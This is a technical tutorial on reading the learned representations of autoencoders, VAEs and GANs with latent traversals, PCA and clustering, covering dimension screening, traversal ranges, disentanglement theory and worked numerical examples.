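# Latent traversals, principal component analysis and clustering as ways to read a learned representation

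## What a latent code is, and what it means to say that it has captured something

A latent code is the list of numbers by which a trained model represents one input. Models that compress images, generate faces or classify sentences all compute such codes on the way from input to output. The numbers have no labels, because training optimizes the output without specifying what any single number should stand for. To learn what the model has learned, researchers therefore have to interpret the codes after training, and they commonly use three methods. A latent traversal varies one number of the code, holds the others fixed and shows the resulting outputs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the codes of a dataset vary most. Clustering sorts the codes into groups. Researchers using any of these methods often conclude something like "the code has captured size", which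 can mean at least four different things.

### Encoder, decoder and code

A dataset might contain greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one square on a black background. The squares differ in size, horizontal position, vertical position and brightness. Properties that differ across the data, like these four, are called factors of variation. Each image consists of 4,096 numbers, but four numbers, one for each factor, would be enough to redraw it.

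An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns short descriptions of images from the images alone. Its encoder turns an image into a latent code of, say, ten numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the decoded image resembles the original. Each of the ten numbers is a latent dimension, and the whole code is a point in a ten-dimensional code space.

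This procedure doesn't force any of the ten numbers to represent size. The encoder could just as well store the positions of the square's left, right and top edges, and its brightness. Size would then be the difference between the left and right positions, and the decoder could redraw every image perfectly even though no single dimension represents size.

### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic form of the autoencoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension, which together define a Gaussian distribution over codes. Training draws ε from a standard normal distribution for each dimension and passes z = μ + σε to the decoder. With μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1, the decoder might receive 1.43 on one pass and 1.62 on the next. It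 must draw nearly the same square from both, so neighbouring codes come to represent similar images.

The designer also fixes a prior before training, a distribution that the codes should follow, usually a standard normal in every dimension. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where x is the image, q(z|x) its cloud, p(z) the prior and p(x|z) the probability that the decoder gives to the image. The first term measures reconstruction. If the decoder's output is Gaussian, it amounts to the squared pixel error with its sign reversed. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the cloud equals the prior and grows as the two move apart. For one Gaussian dimension it comes to ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image costs nothing and carries nothing. The dimension with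 μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.1 costs about 2.9, and at β = 1 it pays its way only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than that. Dimensions that fail this test stay at the prior and become inactive, a complication for anyone who runs a traversal. Without the divergence term the encoder could shrink every cloud to a point, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the VAE would then be a standard autoencoder again.

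Kingma and Welling (2019) show in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that when β = 1, the objective can also be written as the log-probability of the data under the model, minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes for an image and the true distribution of codes that could have produced it. Maximising the objective therefore improves the decoder as a model of the data and the encoder as an inverse of the decoder. The inverse is only approximate, so what holds for the encoder may not hold for the decoder.

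The weight β comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. At β = 1 the model is the plain VAE; above 1, it is penalised more heavily for storing information about the image in the code. They hypothesised that a model with limited capacity, under a prior whose dimensions are independent, would put independent factors of variation into separate dimensions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) similarly says that a higher β limits what the code can hold and encourages a more factorised code. Reconstructions are often blurrier as a result, and the code may lose factors that alter only a few pixels. Higgins and colleagues also found that too large a β mixes the factors again, because the code then has too little capacity to store them all separately.

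Together, the clouds of all the images form the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes that the encoder produces over the whole dataset. Averaged over the data, the divergence term exactly equals the mutual information between images and codes plus the divergence of the aggregate posterior from the prior. The term therefore limits how much information the codes hold about the images and pulls the overall distribution of codes towards the prior. The match is usually imperfect. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) discusses "holes", regions that are likely under the prior but that the encoder almost never fills. The decoder still returns an image for a code from a hole, but it has had almost no training on such codes.

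Other designs handle the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior differently. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) concerns models that do not encode each input as a cloud and match the aggregate posterior to the prior directly. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) instead fits the prior to the aggregate posterior, for a fixed encoder and decoder.

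### Models without an encoder, and what the methods compute

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns a random code into an image, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator acts as a decoder, but there is no encoder, so the GAN does not assign codes to existing images.

The direction in which a model maps between codes and data determines which methods apply to it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, distinguish models that map codes to data, such as GANs, from those that map data to codes, such as the inner layers of a classifier; autoencoders and PCA do both. A traversal needs a map from codes to data, but PCA and clustering need only the codes, so people can apply them to a classifier that doesn't generate images.

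The decoder Jacobian gives in numbers what a traversal shows in pictures. This matrix has one row per pixel and one column per latent dimension, and each entry is the amount that pixel changes per unit change in that dimension. A column arranged as an image shows which pixels would change with a very small step along its dimension. If a dimension stores the right edge of the square and the top and left edges stay fixed, the column is bright along the right and lower sides and close to zero elsewhere. The matrix holds for only one code, so the bright strips are in a different place when the square is.

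PCA takes the codes of many inputs and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Each direction is a principal component, and its explained variance is its share of the codes' total variance. Suppose the squares vary widely in horizontal position and little in size. The left and right edges then mostly move together, so an early component roughly tracks horizontal position, and a later one tracks size, which is the difference between the edges. PCA can therefore find a direction for size even when no single dimension of the code stores it. *Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an autoencoder or VAE with a linear encoder and a linear decoder is effectively PCA.

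Clustering groups codes so that those in the same group are closer together, by some chosen distance, than those in different groups. If the squares came in only two sizes, their codes might form two clumps, and the groups might match the sizes. But the groups could just as well match another difference that moves the codes further apart, such as whether a square is on the left or the right.

### Where traversals come from

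Kingma and Welling's 2013 paper included a forerunner of the latent traversal. They trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on handwritten digits and on faces, laid a grid over the code space and decoded every grid point. The decoded images can show a whole two-dimensional code space on one page. This is not possible with ten dimensions, so the natural substitute is to vary one dimension at a time.

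Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) used that substitute to test InfoGAN, a GAN with an added training term that keeps part of the code recoverable from the generated image. They varied one latent factor at a time and checked whether only one kind of change followed, a test they credit to earlier work on the DC-IGN model. Later papers kept the layout of their figures, in which the chosen dimension changes from left to right and each row has a different random setting of everything else.

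Higgins and colleagues got the starting code by encoding a real image. They then varied one dimension at a time from −3 to 3, three standard deviations of the prior on either side of zero, and held the others fixed. They also proposed a new use for traversals, which was to choose β by inspecting them when no labels exist. On their synthetic shapes, the values chosen by eye closely matched those chosen by a numerical score. However, if someone selected a model for its clean traversals, those traversals are weaker evidence about the model.

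### Four claims

Applied to the squares, "the code has captured size" can make any of these claims:

1. Prediction: the size of the square can be worked out from its code.
2. Control: a change in the code changes the size of the square that the decoder draws.
3. Isolation: one latent dimension holds size and nothing else.
4. Use: the model relies on size in doing its task.

Claim 1 concerns the encoder and the dataset. One tests it by fitting a predictor from codes to measured sizes on some images and scoring it on others. The claim is modest, since one can also predict size from the raw image by counting bright pixels. A good score indicates that information about size survived the compression and, if a simple predictor is enough, that this information is easy to access. But a code can also pass because size is correlated with something else in the dataset. If large squares are mostly on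 the left, a code that stores only position will predict size better than chance.

Claim 2 concerns the decoder, so it can hold for a GAN that has no encoder. It can also fail. Chen and colleagues observe that the generator of a standard GAN can ignore an added code, and when they varied the code in one they trained for comparison, it produced no change they could interpret. Separate tests of their own model support both claims about digits. Changing a ten-way code usually switched the digit in the generated image, which demonstrates control. The same code, with each of its ten values matched to a digit, classified handwritten digits with 5% error, which demonstrates prediction.

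The code made of edges satisfies claims 1 and 2 but fails claim 3. Subtracting the left edge from the right gives the size, and moving the right edge changes the size but also shifts the centre. A code is disentangled when each factor of variation has its own dimension or set of dimensions. Claim 3 is the strict version for a single factor, requiring that one dimension respond only to size and that no other dimension carry size. Statistical independence between dimensions does not guarantee disentanglement. Higgins and colleagues make this point about PCA, whose components need not line up with the factors that generated the data.

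They measured disentanglement on 737,280 black-and-white images of hearts, ovals and squares, in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, six sizes and 40 rotations. For each trial they picked one factor, drew pairs of images that matched in that factor and varied freely in the others, and averaged the absolute differences between the paired codes. A linear classifier then predicted the shared factor from that average. Its accuracy was 99.2% for a model with β = 4, 61.6% for a plain VAE of the same architecture, and 84.9% for ten principal components of the pixels. In the model with β = 4, one dimension followed size, one followed each coordinate of position, and two shared rotation, apparently as a sine and a cosine. In the plain VAE, all dimensions but one mixed at least two factors. Such mixed codes often gave the sharpest reconstructions, so a good output is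 not evidence for claim 3. Whether training without labels can be expected to yield disentangled codes is a separate question, discussed with the meaning of single dimensions.

Claim 4 depends on the task. An autoencoder has to redraw its input, so a change of size in the output is already some evidence of use. But *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that autoencoders are now often components of larger systems. Suppose a second network receives the codes and sorts the squares into bright and dark. Size may be predictable from the code and visible in every traversal even though the second network's output does not depend on it. Testing claim 4 then requires changing size in the code and checking whether that output changes.

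None of the three methods supports all four claims, and a method often needs an added step to support a given claim. For example, according to Ross and colleagues, two-dimensional PCA views can help people see what information a representation preserves, but they do not explain its individual dimensions.

| Claim | Latent traversal | PCA | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | No; it compares no codes with measured sizes | Yes, if position along a component tracks measured size | Coarsely, if the groups differ in measured size |
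| 2. Control | Yes, for the starting codes and range shown | Only if one also decodes codes moved along the component | Only if one also decodes codes moved from group to group |
| 3. Isolation | In part; one must traverse the other dimensions too, from many starting codes | No; a component usually combines several dimensions | No |
| 4. Use | Only where the decoded output is itself the task | No, but a component can supply a direction to change in a further test | No, but a difference between groups can supply such a direction |

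## How to run a latent traversal

A latent traversal shows whether a change in the code changes the output, but only for the codes that someone decodes. The starting code, the range and the step size are therefore part of the result. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Screen out inactive dimensions. For each latent dimension, average the divergence from the prior over the dataset, and set aside the dimensions that score close to zero.
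2. Pick starting codes. Encode a random sample of inputs held out from training. With a VAE, use the mean that the encoder outputs for each input.
3. Pick a range for each dimension, based on the values that real codes take in it.
4. Pick the steps, that is, how many values to try within the range and how far apart.
5. Decode. Copy the starting code, replace one coordinate with each value in turn, and run the decoder on every copy. Decode the unchanged starting code too, for comparison.
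6. Measure how the output changes from step to step, in a property such as size or position.
7. Write down a reading that gives the settings, the change and the starting codes that did not show it.

### Screening out inactive dimensions

The score is the divergence term of the VAE objective, which for one image and one dimension comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

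in nats, the unit of information that goes with the natural logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An inactive dimension, with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 for every image, scores 0. Now take a dimension with σ² = 0.05 for every image and means whose squares average 0.95. It scores ½(0.95 + 0.05 + 3.00 − 1), or about 1.5 nats. The means of different images lie far apart compared with the noise around each mean, so a single draw says a good deal about which image went in.

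A divergence can't be negative, so checking for negative values is a quick test of any implementation. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (Vemishetty and Arora, 2025) prints the formula with its sign reversed. Screening with that version would rank the dimensions backwards.

Dimensions that score zero are common. *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes this state as posterior collapse: the posterior, meaning the encoder's distribution of codes for a given input, matches the prior in some or all latent dimensions for every input. Once a dimension has collapsed, the decoder learns to ignore its noise, and changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement.

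Powerful decoders make collapse more likely. Tu and colleagues trained VAEs with 32 latent dimensions on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, with a decoder that draws an image pixel by pixel and bases each pixel on those already drawn. Such a decoder can produce a plausible character with little information from the code. Only two of the 32 dimensions stayed active in a plain VAE. Six stayed active when the weight on the divergence rose gradually from 0.1 to 1 over the first ten epochs, and 27 did when the weight stopped rising at 0.9. VAEs with 8, 16 and 64 dimensions kept 5, 7 and 4 active, so adding dimensions made no clear difference. All models used the same seed, so a difference as small as 5 versus 7 means little.

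Tu and colleagues counted a dimension as active if the variance of its means across the dataset exceeded 0.01. This test and the divergence can give different results. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 1 for every image has a divergence of 0.5 nats but carries no information, since its mean never varies. A dimension whose means have a variance of 0.09 around zero, with σ² = 0.91, passes the variance test but has a divergence of only about 0.05 nats. Computing both numbers, sorting the dimensions and looking for a gap is safer than trusting a fixed cutoff.

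Testing one dimension at a time doesn't show whether the rejected dimensions have an effect together. To check this, Tu and colleagues moved from the zero code to random points at a distance of 10, changing all 32 dimensions at once. The characters changed visibly along the way. When the team repeated this with the two active dimensions held at zero, the outputs looked like unrelated random samples, so the other 30 dimensions had no visible effect even in combination.

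The decoder samples each image pixel by pixel, so its outputs vary even when the code doesn't change. Anyone who skips the screening may therefore traverse an inactive dimension, get a row of varied characters, and mistake the variation for a trend. Decoding the same code several times shows how large this random variation is.

The divergence isn't available for a plain autoencoder, which has no prior, or a GAN, which has no encoder. For these models, one can disturb a dimension and measure how much the output changes. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, did this for groups of dimensions in VAEs trained on simulated galaxy images. They encoded 1,000 test images, added Gaussian noise to one group of dimensions and decoded the result. They scored the outputs with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness,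 contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The further the score fell below that of undisturbed codes, the more the decoder depended on the group. They state that their traversal figure shows only the six most sensitive of the ten dimensions.

A dimension may be active even if its row doesn't change, because it may hold information used for another output. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, trained a VAE on pairs of handwritten digits. Both images in a pair showed the same digit, each rotated by its own random angle, and each had its own decoder. Some dimensions were meant to encode what the two images shared, and others what was unique to one of them. Traversing the dimensions for the second image left the decoded first image unchanged, as intended, so someone who looked only at the first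 decoder's output would have called them inactive.

### Choosing starting codes

The simplest starting code has every dimension at zero, the centre of a standard normal prior. Tu and colleagues used it for their single-dimension traversals. It requires no data and no choices, but it can be atypical. If 32 active dimensions follow the prior, the codes lie about √32 ≈ 5.7 from zero, and almost none lie close to it. The decoder has then had little training near the zero code and may produce an image that resembles no input, such as a shape between a heart and a square. With only two active dimensions the problem disappears, because many codes fall near zero in both.

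Encoding a real input gives a starting code like those the decoder was trained on. Kleinman and colleagues show traversals from encoded inputs and traversals of the prior in separate figures, which is useful because the two can look different for the same model. Ganguli and colleagues, like Higgins and colleagues, start from one encoded image, but a traversal from a single input shows only how the dimension affects that input.

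In *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022) moved three codes along the same direction in the latent space of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates photorealistic faces. (A direction changes several latent dimensions in fixed proportions, and can be traversed in the same way as a single dimension.) The direction stood for youth. Moving the first code changed little besides the person's age. Moving the second also changed the smile, and moving the third removed the person's glasses as the face grew younger. Anyone who had seen only the first traversal would have concluded that the direction isolates age.

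The third row also shows why the problem is easy to miss. A traversal can remove glasses only from a face that has them, so starting only from faces without glasses would not have revealed the effect, however many were tried. Where researchers know that the data contains distinct groups, such as faces with and without glasses, they should take starting codes from each one.

The edge code from the example of squares on a black background has a similar dependence. Raising the dimension for the right edge enlarges a square in the middle of the image, but a square that already touches the right border has no room to grow. If the left edge is at pixel 40, any value that puts the right edge at pixel 30 describes a square that can't exist. Each value may be common in the dataset even though the combination never occurs, and the decoder will still output an image. Re-encoding that image is one way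 to detect such combinations.

The number of starting codes needed depends on how rare an exception one wants to catch. Suppose a dimension behaves differently for one input in five. The chance that five random starting codes include none of these inputs is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 20 starting codes, it is about 1%. Five are therefore enough for a figure but too few to support a claim that a dimension always does the same thing.

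Running a traversal from many starting codes shows how a direction's effect depends on the starting code. Jeong and colleagues examined a StyleGAN direction for smiling that an unsupervised method had found. It changed the smile less consistently than a direction found with labels, but it had a clear effect on one group of starting codes, those that produced children's faces.

### Choosing the range and the steps

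Published traversals use very different ranges. Higgins and colleagues used −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of a standard normal distribution. Tu and colleagues used 100 points from −10 to 10. If the codes follow the prior, only 30 of those points lie within three standard deviations of zero, and the other 70 images come from codes that the encoder almost never produces.

Both ranges are fixed in advance, on the assumption that codes have a standard deviation near 1. Vemishetty and Arora found that the standard deviation was far below 1 for some dimensions of VAEs they had trained on images of squares, circles and triangles. They replaced −3 to 3 with a range from 1.5 times the smallest code value to 1.5 times the largest in a batch of 128 images.

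If a dimension's codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a value of 3 is ten standard deviations from the mean. In a seven-step traversal at −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, only 0 is a value that real inputs produce, since even 1 is more than three standard deviations away. Nearly all the dataset's variation along this dimension lies between −0.9 and 0.9, a range the traversal samples only at 0. The other six images may look dramatic or broken, but they show how the decoder extrapolates, not what the dimension does for real inputs.

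The table gives the outer limit of each range for normally distributed codes centred on zero.

| Range | Limit if the standard deviation is 1 | Limit if it is 0.3 | Distance of the second limit from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 (Higgins and colleagues) | 3 | 3 | 10 standard deviations |
| −10 to 10 (Tu and colleagues) | 10 | 10 | 33 standard deviations |
| Smallest to largest of 128 codes | about 2.6 | about 0.8 | 2.6 standard deviations |
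| 1.5 times smallest and largest of 128 codes (Vemishetty and Arora) | about 3.9 | about 1.2 | 3.9 standard deviations |
| 1st to 99th percentile | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 standard deviations |

Ranges taken from the data adapt to the spread of the codes. However, the smallest and largest values depend on just two images and move further out as the sample grows. Multiplying both values by 1.5 deliberately extends the range beyond the observed codes, but this fails if a dimension isn't centred near zero. For codes between 2 and 4, it gives a range from 3 to 6, which misses the codes below 3. Percentiles avoid these problems and are a sensible default. They leave out the rarest inputs, so a second traversal out to the extremes is worthwhile if those matter.

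With a VAE, the spread of a dimension can be measured on the means or on the sampled codes, and the two may differ. Suppose the means have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each image's distribution has a variance σ² of 0.91. The codes that the decoder received in training then had a total variance of 0.09 + 0.91 = 1, so 3 is only three standard deviations out. This is the weak dimension from the screening example, at 0.05 nats. If the variance of the means is instead 0.08 and σ² is 0.01, the codes themselves have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the dimension scores about 1.8 nats. This dimension carries plenty of information within a narrow range, and a traversal from −3 to 3 goes ten standard deviations out, far beyond the codes used in training. VAE training discourages this second case, because stretching the dimension would lower the penalty without harming the reconstruction. A plain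 autoencoder has no such penalty, so its codes can have any scale.

More steps show finer detail but produce more images to inspect. Traversing ten dimensions in seven steps from each of five starting codes produces 350 images. A computer decodes these in moments, but a person has to look at them. If screening removes five of the dimensions, 175 images remain. The reduction is larger for the VAE of Tu and colleagues. Traversing all 32 dimensions at 100 points each produces 3,200 images per starting code, but traversing only the two active dimensions produces 200.

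Seven steps are usually enough to show a gradual change, but not to locate a sudden one, such as a switch from a square to a heart between two neighbouring values. Starting with a coarse traversal and adding steps where neighbouring outputs differ most takes less computation than using fine steps everywhere.

Researchers should also say whether they set the coordinate to a given value or add an amount to its current value. If one starting code has 1.8 in the traversed dimension and another has −0.6, adding 2 takes them to 3.8 and 1.4, so the same column of the figure shows different values of the coordinate. Jeong and colleagues avoid this for arbitrary directions by first removing from the code z its component along the unit-length direction a, which gives z − (a·z)a, and then taking equal steps in both directions along a. For a single latent dimension, this means setting the coordinate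 to zero first.

### Measuring the change and writing the reading

Nobody can reliably compare the rows for 50 starting codes by eye, because small changes are easy to miss and random ones can look like trends. For the squares, a short program can measure the side length, centre and brightness in every output. Faces are harder to measure. Jeong and colleagues ran each generated face through classifiers trained to score attributes such as smiling, youth and glasses, and kept the continuous scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. For each starting code, they fitted a straight line to the series of scores for each attribute. They recorded the line's slope, which gives the direction and rate of change, and its R², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for.

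Suppose that a traversal from −3 to 3 produced these side lengths for four starting codes:

| Starting code | Side length in pixels at the seven steps | Slope per unit | R² | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 12 |
| B | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8 | −2.0 | 1.00 | 12 |
| C | 10, 13, 15, 16, 15, 13, 10 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 6 |
| D | 14, 14, 14, 14, 14, 20, 20 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 6 |

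The average slope of A and B is zero, though the dimension controls size strongly in both, so a report should include the distribution of slopes, as Jeong and colleagues do with a histogram for each attribute, and not just the average. In C the square grows and then shrinks, which the fitted line doesn't show. Jeong and colleagues state that their fits assume scores mostly rise, fall or stay constant along the direction. The last column of the table is a simple safeguard for cases where they don't. In D the size jumps between two steps, but the slope looks like steady growth, and the low R² is the only hint of the jump.

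These measurements revealed side effects in StyleGAN that could easily have been missed in a handful of images. A direction for smiling changed few attributes, and the main ones made sense together, since high cheekbones, for example, accompany a smile. A direction for having no beard changed many more. Moving along the direction for youth tended to lower the score for "male", and many of the faces became female. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the training photographs contained more older men than older women.

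However, the scores are only as reliable as the classifiers. A classifier that has learned to associate glasses with age may score a face as younger when only the glasses have gone. Researchers therefore still need to look at the images behind unusual scores. For example, along the smiling direction, the score for bags under the eyes rose for most starting codes but fell for a few. In the images for those few, glasses had appeared as the smile grew.

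Attribute scores also miss changes that no classifier covers. Jeong and colleagues therefore compared traversals by the generator's internal activations too. They recorded one layer's activations at every step, took the differences between successive steps, and placed traversals with similar differences close together on a two-dimensional map. A group that sits apart from the others on the map is worth inspecting even if its attribute scores are unremarkable. SSIM between successive outputs is a simpler check that also responds to many visible changes without anyone having to name them first.

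Measurement can matter even when every row looks unchanged. In one of Ganguli and colleagues' models, the dimensions without an assigned physical factor seemed to jointly represent the galaxy's brightness, based on scatterplots of codes against brightness. Yet traversing these dimensions produced no noticeable change, possibly because each one shifts the brightness too little to see. Measuring the total light in each decoded image or changing the dimensions together would show whether this is the reason.

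The written interpretation of a traversal should be specific enough for someone else to repeat it and find exceptions. Vemishetty and Arora sort their traversals by whether no factor, one factor or several factors noticeably change. These categories are a reasonable start, but they assigned them by eye and chose to show some of the more meaningful examples, so readers can't tell from the figures how common each category was. They also point out that two dimensions may each change the same single factor. Even if only size changes in one row, other dimensions may also change size.

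For the right-edge dimension of the squares, a good reading might be: "Raising dimension 4 from its 1st to its 99th percentile, in seven steps, enlarged the square by 1.8 to 2.2 pixels per unit in 46 of 50 encoded test images. The centre moved right and down by half as much. In the other four images, the square already touched the border and did not grow." This supports the claim that the dimension controls size within the stated range, but rules out the claim that it controls only size, because position changes too. "Dimension 4 is size" would leave out the moving centre and the four exceptions.

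### When the model has no decoder

To run a traversal on a classifier, one can train a separate decoder after training the classifier. The encoder's weights stay fixed while it produces codes for many images, and the decoder learns to reconstruct each image from its code.

Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, did this for three encoders. One was trained to predict a single number computed from the factors of variation in each image, one was trained to predict ten such numbers at once, and one was left untrained with random weights. All three decoders had the same architecture and minimised the squared pixel error. Reconstructions from the ten-task encoder's codes were sharp, while those from the single-task encoder's codes were blurry, similar to those from the untrained encoder.

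They then encoded one image from the dataset of hearts, ovals and squares that Higgins and colleagues had used, and varied each dimension from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With the ten-task encoder, changing one dimension moved the shape and changing another resized it. With the single-task encoder, even slight changes to any dimension degraded the image, and the untrained encoder did even worse.

Since the decoders had the same design and the encoders stayed fixed, the difference in sharpness indicates how much of the image each code preserves in a form that such a decoder can use. The degraded traversals are harder to interpret because none of the encoders had a prior to give its codes a standard scale, so a range from −1 to 1 could be narrow for one and very wide for another. Scaling the range to the spread of each encoder's codes would show whether the degradation came from the codes or from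 the range.

An added decoder also limits what a traversal can show about the original model. Training on squared error pushes the decoder to output the average of all the training images that share a code. If the code doesn't determine a property, the decoder fills it in with what is typical of the dataset. For example, if the code again stores only position, and large squares in the dataset are mostly on the left, the added decoder will draw larger squares as the position moves left. The traversal will seem to show a dimension that controls size, but the decoder learned that correlation from its training images.

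Such a traversal is therefore evidence about which images tend to go with which codes. It shows that changing the dimension changes the added decoder's output, but not that the classifier itself uses the dimension.

Two precautions make an added decoder more trustworthy. The first is to report its reconstruction error on held-out images before showing any traversal, because a decoder that can't reconstruct an image from its unchanged code is little help in interpreting changed codes. The second is to train several decoders that differ only in random seed and run the same traversal through each. A change that appears with only one decoder comes from that decoder, not from the code.

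## When a single latent dimension has a meaning of its own

When we traverse one dimension at a time, we assume that the latent dimensions are the right directions to move in. They may not be, even in a model that reconstructs every input perfectly and matches its prior exactly.

### The same model, rotated by 45 degrees

Suppose that images of squares differ only in size a and brightness b, and that a and b, in standard deviations from their averages, are independent standard normals. One model uses the code (a, b). Another uses the code (u, v), where

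$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is the first code rotated by 45 degrees. Since u and v are also independent standard normals, the second code fits the prior as well as the first does. If the second decoder begins by undoing the rotation, it produces the same images.

The traversals differ, however. Moving a from 0 to 2 raises the size by 2 and leaves the brightness unchanged, while moving u from 0 to 2 raises both by 1.41. An observer who sees the squares grow larger and brighter together might conclude that the model has learned a single property such as "prominence". The change is smooth and the same from every starting code, so no choice of starting codes, range or step size would expose the mixture. Any angle other than 45 degrees would also give a code that fits equally well.

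### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem assumes two or more factors z that are statistically independent, so that their joint density is the product of the separate densities. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the space of factor values onto itself, with two properties:

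- f(z) has the same distribution as z.
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j almost everywhere, so changing any one factor changes every component of f(z).

In the example, f is the rotation. The factors don't have to be Gaussian, since one can convert uniform factors to standard normals through their quantiles, rotate them, and convert them back to uniform factors.

If f is an invertible function that mixes the dimensions of z, a decoder that starts from z generates exactly the same distribution of images as one that starts from f(z) and first inverts f. A code that disentangles z is entangled with respect to f(z), and the images contain no evidence about which set of factors is the real one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this result holds even with infinite data.

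The theorem puts no restrictions on the decoder or the data, so its conclusion may not hold when they are restricted. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice if the training method favours some solutions over others and those solutions match the real factors in the dataset. Researchers in nonlinear independent component analysis, who try to recover independent sources from mixed signals, face the same problem. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), infinitely many solutions exist without additional structure, and recent methods resolve the ambiguity with side information such as labels.

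### How much depends on the seed

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They used six methods, all VAEs with some form of extra penalty, and trained each at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each setting. Every model had the same network architecture, with ten latent dimensions. They then scored every model on several measures of disentanglement.

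The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. A clean traversal in a published figure may therefore result more from one lucky training run than from the proposed method.

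Locatello and colleagues also found no way to recognise, without labels, the runs that happened to disentangle well. Reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior and the value of the training objective had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one dataset and reusing them on another, but the resulting model was at least as good as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials.

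Traversals usually start from the encoder's means, which can be correlated even when the sampled codes are not. As the penalty grew stronger, the dimensions of the sampled codes generally became less correlated, but those of the means became more correlated. The only exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the means.

### Why VAEs often align with meaningful factors anyway

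Higgins and colleagues obtained separate dimensions for size and for each coordinate of position, which is surprising if every rotation fits equally well. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) trace this separation to the encoder's Gaussians, which have diagonal covariance matrices and so no correlations between dimensions. They assume that designers chose diagonal matrices mainly for computational convenience.

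The diagonal form breaks the rotation symmetry. Suppose that the model with the code (a, b) stores size precisely and brightness loosely. The cloud of codes for one image is then a narrow ellipse parallel to the axes. Rotating the code by 45 degrees tilts the ellipse, which makes the noise in u and v correlated. The encoder can't output a tilted ellipse, so the rotated model has to use a different cloud. The argument that this cloud is worse has three steps:

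1. In an active dimension σ² is small, so the divergence term is close to ½(μ² − ln σ² − 1). A rotation doesn't change the sum of the μ². Holding the divergence constant therefore fixes the product of the variances σ², and less noise in one dimension means more in another.
2. Small noise changes the output almost linearly. The expected squared error it causes is the sum of ‖cⱼ‖²σⱼ² over the dimensions, where cⱼ is column j of the decoder Jacobian. For a fixed product of variances, the sum is smallest when all its terms are equal, so dimensions with a large effect on the image get little noise. The size of this minimum depends on the product of the column lengths.
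3. Rotating the code changes the lengths of the columns but not the volume of the box they span. For a given volume, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are at right angles.

The noise therefore adds the least error when the columns of the decoder Jacobian are orthogonal. For example, suppose the size and brightness columns are orthogonal, with squared lengths of 16 and 1, and the product of the two variances is 1. The smallest possible error is then 2√(16 × 1) = 8. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have a squared length of 8.5, and the smallest possible error is 17. The rotated model has more than twice the error for the same divergence, so training moves away from it.

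The proof by Rolínek and colleagues covers only this part of training. It keeps the reconstructions from the mean codes fixed and optimises the rotation and the noise. It also assumes that every dimension is either clearly active or clearly inactive. In their experiments, the simplified divergence stayed within 3% of the true divergence for at least the last 90% of training.

They tested the explanation on dSprites, Higgins and colleagues' dataset of hearts, ovals and squares. Their control was a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise, which restores the rotation symmetry. Their disentanglement score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the best dimension predicts each factor than the second best does.

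| Model | Distance of the decoder Jacobian from orthogonality | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Plain VAE | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.62 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 1.73 | 0.12 |
| Random decoder | 1.86 | not applicable |

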